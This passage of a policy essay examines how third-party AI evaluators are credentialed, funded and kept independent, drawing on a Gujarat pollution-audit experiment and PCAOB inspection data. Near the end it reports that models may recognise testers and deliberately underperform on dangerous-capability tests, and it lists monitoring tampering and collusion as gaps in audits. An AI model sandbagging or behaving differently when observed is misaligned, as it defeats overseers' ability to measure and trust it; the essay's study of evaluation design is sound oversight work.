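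Legislators could limit the damage from a bad choice by accepting a title "or equivalent evidence of competence". This would help Callum only if someone assessed the equivalent evidence. California's agency could do so if it hired a few experts, or it could let applicants take a practical test. Illinois has no such assessment before an audit begins, so cautious lawyers there would probably choose the person with the title.

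Legal recognition of a title should also expire after about three years unless the regulator renews it. The regulator could then compare title holders' audits with other people's before deciding. Without an expiry date, ending the law's reliance on a credential can take decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission began to rely on recognised agencies' credit ratings in 1975, and Congress didn't order federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules until 2010.

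## What a personal title cannot supply: access, independence and sound methods

A regulator could recognise the right title and still get a misleading report from someone who holds it. Suppose Ines, the machine learning researcher among the three invented candidates, has since learned to spot network faults and conflicts of interest, and has earned a demanding title. A developer hires her for three weeks to find out whether its new model deceives people.

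The developer lets her test the model through its API, the interface that outside programs use, but limits her to 300 conversations. She finds no deception in them and correctly reports that the true rate is probably below 1%. If customers have a million similar conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 deceptions a day. She can't examine the model's internal activity, and nobody has told her that the company's own engineers use a second version with weaker safeguards.

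Ines has made no mistake. But a board member who saw a respected title beside a clean result might well conclude that the model was honest, and Ines didn't have the access to establish that.

### Access, scope and publication

Fathom writes that the access an evaluator gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology". Brundage and colleagues treat API access with generous limits as the minimum. For firmer conclusions, evaluators may need to examine a model's internals, modify it, or test a version without safety guardrails to see the worst it could do. They also need to know what else the company is running, because a developer may have dozens of versions of a model at once and can change a filter or connect a new tool the day after a test ends.

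Companies have good reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Technology may eventually make access less risky. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, though so far only on small models that no customer uses.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to people, so giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. A title might make staff more willing to talk to an evaluator, but it would not oblige them to.

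Even a competent audit can be of little use if its scope is badly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A developer that controls which reports are published can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest and holds the same title. Suppose a model is dangerous and any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of discovering this. A developer that hires one evaluator gets a wrongly clean report 30% of the time. If it quietly hires three who work independently, it gets at least one clean report to publish 66% of the time.

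Dario Amodei's plan for evaluators inside Anthropic includes a partial safeguard that would bar the company from redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". The company would presumably decide what was security-sensitive enough to redact, and an evaluator who disagreed would need a contract that referred the dispute to someone else.

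### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence on whether qualified auditors tell the truth, from a field experiment in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit.

On paper, the requirements for auditors were quite strict. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. Teams had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

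But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of them stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

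- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. The plants responded by polluting less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

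In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared the same firm's reports under each system, so better auditors do not explain it. The firms had the same certificates in both cases, but they reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose or paid them and somebody might check their reports.

The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped. The new system did not end false reporting. Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret in AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two good AI evaluators may choose different tests and reach different results, as AISI and Irregular did with GPT-6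 Astra. An evaluator who wanted to please a client could therefore slant a report without inventing any numbers.

### How often licensed accountants fall short

Accountants who audit American public companies need a licence, a far stronger credential than EUR ING. They also face regular inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table gives the latest results for the six largest firms, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

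| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for the profession, reports that the six firms had an average deficiency rate of 13% across the 312 audits inspected in 2025, down from 26%. Among all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 39% of audits. In 2025 inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026), a sample of 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026).

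These rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short, since inspectors mostly select audits that look risky. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) found that only one of the 312 audits led a company to restate its accounts. Still, inspectors regularly find licensed accountants signing opinions without enough evidence. The licence also cannot explain the large differences between firms, because accountants at BDO and Deloitte need the same one. Some of the gap may come from the firms' different clients, but staffing, training and internal review probably matter a great deal.

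The sudden improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance alone produced the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8%. The firms may have become much better, as EY says it did after investing $1 billion. Or the inspectors may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Outsiders can't tell, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections to them confidential.

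### Grading the audit and its conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade each audit by how much confidence a reader can place in its conclusion. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, and written statements from the company | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
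| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, up to several million dollars a year | All models, including their internals, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, at a similar or higher cost | The same, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

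They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought that, with heavy investment in the necessary technology, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Transluce's staff are spending six weeks at OpenAI. That length would fit AAL-1, but because they work on site, they may see some of what AAL-2 requires.

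Ines could carry out an AAL-1 audit for one client and lead an AAL-2 audit for another, and her title would be the same on both reports. If the reports gave only her title, a reader could not tell that she had taken most of the first client's statements on trust.

The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce, METR, AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch, promised "a new standard for independent evaluations". Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should disclose who they are, what they examined, how the developer limited their access, what they may not publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their fee must not depend on the result, and they should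 be free to choose their own methods.

AEF-1 would have improved Ines's report considerably, because readers would have learned about the cap of 300 conversations, but it would not have lifted the cap. A title could support the standard if its code of conduct obliged holders to make these disclosures in every report they signed. The evaluator could then tell a reluctant developer that the disclosures were not negotiable. The rule would work much better, though, if buyers and regulators expected the same disclosures from evaluators without the title.

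Developers should also face some consequence for refusing access. Financial auditors may have to qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without a good reason, with arbitration for disputes.

### Who pays, and who checks

A fee that does not depend on the result only partly protects an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator may still want to work for the same client next year. Financial auditors commonly see a threat to a firm's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluation firm that earned all its income equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% from each, which is above both limits. To get below them, it would also need work outside frontier AI.

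Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and the businesses that use AI in risky settings. They see promise in insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer has little reason to care about a harm its policies exclude, and some insurers are moving to exclude harms from AI. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between the options, because the evidence is thin, but they wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

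A plan published in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a federal clearinghouse that would also assign the auditors, which would bring it closer to the Gujarat experiment. In Gujarat, though, the researchers raised the money themselves. Nobody has tested whether companies that pay into a fund voluntarily would influence it by threatening to leave.

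Social ties, as well as money, can put pressure on auditors. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want would be a non-profit similar to the PCAOB. Besides revoking credentials, it would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. If a repeat cost as much as the original, repeating one in five AAL-1 audits would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the price of every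 AAL-1 audit. That seems reasonable, since auditors could not predict which audits would be repeated.

The doubts about the PCAOB's latest figures suggest that an AI inspectorate should change this model by publishing how many draft findings its board removed and why, leaving out confidential details. Otherwise, a fall in reported deficiencies could mean either that auditors had improved or that a government had pressured the inspectors.

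Governments could also run some evaluations themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle tests through an API and audits of governance and security. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

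The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division produces better audits. Its reasoning is still persuasive for the most sensitive tests, because a government institute does not need a developer's fees and can give its staff security clearance. But the institute may have other reasons to be lenient, particularly if ministers want the country's AI companies to succeed.

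### Organisations or people first

The strongest argument for starting with organisations is that they supply most of what a frontier audit needs. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match every role on the development team, which a title holder cannot do alone. Nor can a title holder alone maintain a secure room for a model that hostile governments would like to steal. An organisation can also have a second person review every report, and can carry enough insurance to compensate anyone harmed by a careless one.

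European officials already seem to be looking beyond personal qualifications. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications external evaluators should have, and asked about requirements for organisations.

But if a firm earned accreditation because of four outstanding biologists and three of them left, a client might not find out until the next inspection. The managers of a disgraced firm can also close it and open another under a new name. A personal title follows them, so if the committee that awards it has removed a manager for rewriting a conclusion, the register will still record the removal when the new firm bids for work.

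Naming a person also makes an individual responsible, not just a company. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them. They suggest that AI audits may need signatures too, partly to discourage a qualified lead from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work.

For frontier audits, the case for accrediting organisations first seems stronger. If an accredited firm's staff have no titles, a client can still ask about their experience, but even a brilliant title holder can't do the work without secure facilities and colleagues. The exception is the lead auditor, who decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion and may have to resist an employer. The Gujarat auditors belonged to certified teams, so certifying groups clearly doesn't remove the need for independence either.

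### An evaluator who refuses to sign

Suppose Ines now works for an accredited audit firm. Her manager wants her to sign a report that calls a developer's deception tests adequate. She refuses because she thinks they are inadequate.

If the title's code forbids holders to sign a conclusion they don't believe, an evaluator who is pressed to sign one can tell her manager that she would lose the title, and a nervous manager may back down. This works best if she values the title more than her job and the firm needs title holders. If neither is true, the manager can dismiss her and ask a colleague to sign.

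Whether the code would help her in court is uncertain. In many American states, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, but not for one that violates public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor said that her employer had forced her out because she objected to a planned drug trial. New Jersey's highest court ruled against the doctor. It accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but said that a code serving only the profession's own interests probably would not.

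By contrast, the Colorado Supreme Court let an accountant sue the employer that had dismissed her in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), because the conduct rules she relied on could express public policy. A state accountancy board had made those rules under a statute, and a private title for AI evaluators would lack that authority. A code that clearly put public safety first might persuade some judges, but Ines would be unwise to rely on it. Whistleblowing laws might protect her if she reported wrongdoing, with or without a title.

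Even if an evaluator won a dispute with her employer, the developer could still go to another firm. Accountancy has rules to address this problem. Auditors who leave a listed British company must explain why, and American public companies must disclose disagreements with an auditor who has left. Under accountants' codes, a prospective auditor should also generally ask the previous one whether there is any reason to turn the job down.

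A body that awards a voluntary title could copy the last of these rules without legislation. Before taking over Ines's audit, a title holder would have to ask her why she had stopped. Ines could answer only if her contract allowed it, so the code should forbid title holders to accept confidentiality clauses that would prevent them from answering. The developer could avoid the question by hiring someone without the title, though a board or an insurer might then ask why.

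Ines might also fear that the developer would sue her if her refusal became public and its share price fell. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, could decline to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, with the rules written so that somebody remains liable for any harm. Following a respected code could help an auditor meet those conditions, but a legislature would have to provide the protection. In the meantime, developers could promise in their contracts not to retaliate.

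### What evaluators cannot yet measure

Even with better access and complete independence, evaluators would still need sound tests. A good test must measure what it claims to measure, in conditions that resemble real use. Scientists settled long ago how to do this for a chemical in waste water, but they have not done so for an AI system's tendency to deceive. UK AISI (2026) reports that the international network of government AI institutes completed its first best practice guidance only this year, and that members who met in Seoul raised open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents shared approaches as something governments and businesses still need.

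Transluce found that models can also adapt to whoever seems to be testing them, and they might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Ines's estimate of less than 1% would then describe only how the model behaves when it recognises an evaluator. Running 30,000 conversations instead of 300 would make her estimate more precise but wouldn't fix this problem.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. A sample of real conversations could reveal deception that is already common, but it would be a poor way to find out what a model would do with more power than anyone has yet given it. Steinhardt also says it is hard to tell when a model has recognised its user: "We don't really know how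 to solve it as a field."

A committee can reasonably certify that someone understands these problems, chooses sensible tests and doesn't overstate the results, but not that they can establish whether a frontier model is safe, because nobody has yet shown how to do that reliably. If a model that Ines had passed later deceived its users in a way no existing test could detect, the committee could fairly take away her title only if she had overstated her evidence. She would have done so, for example, if she had written that the model was honest when she knew only that it had not deceived her in 300 conversations.
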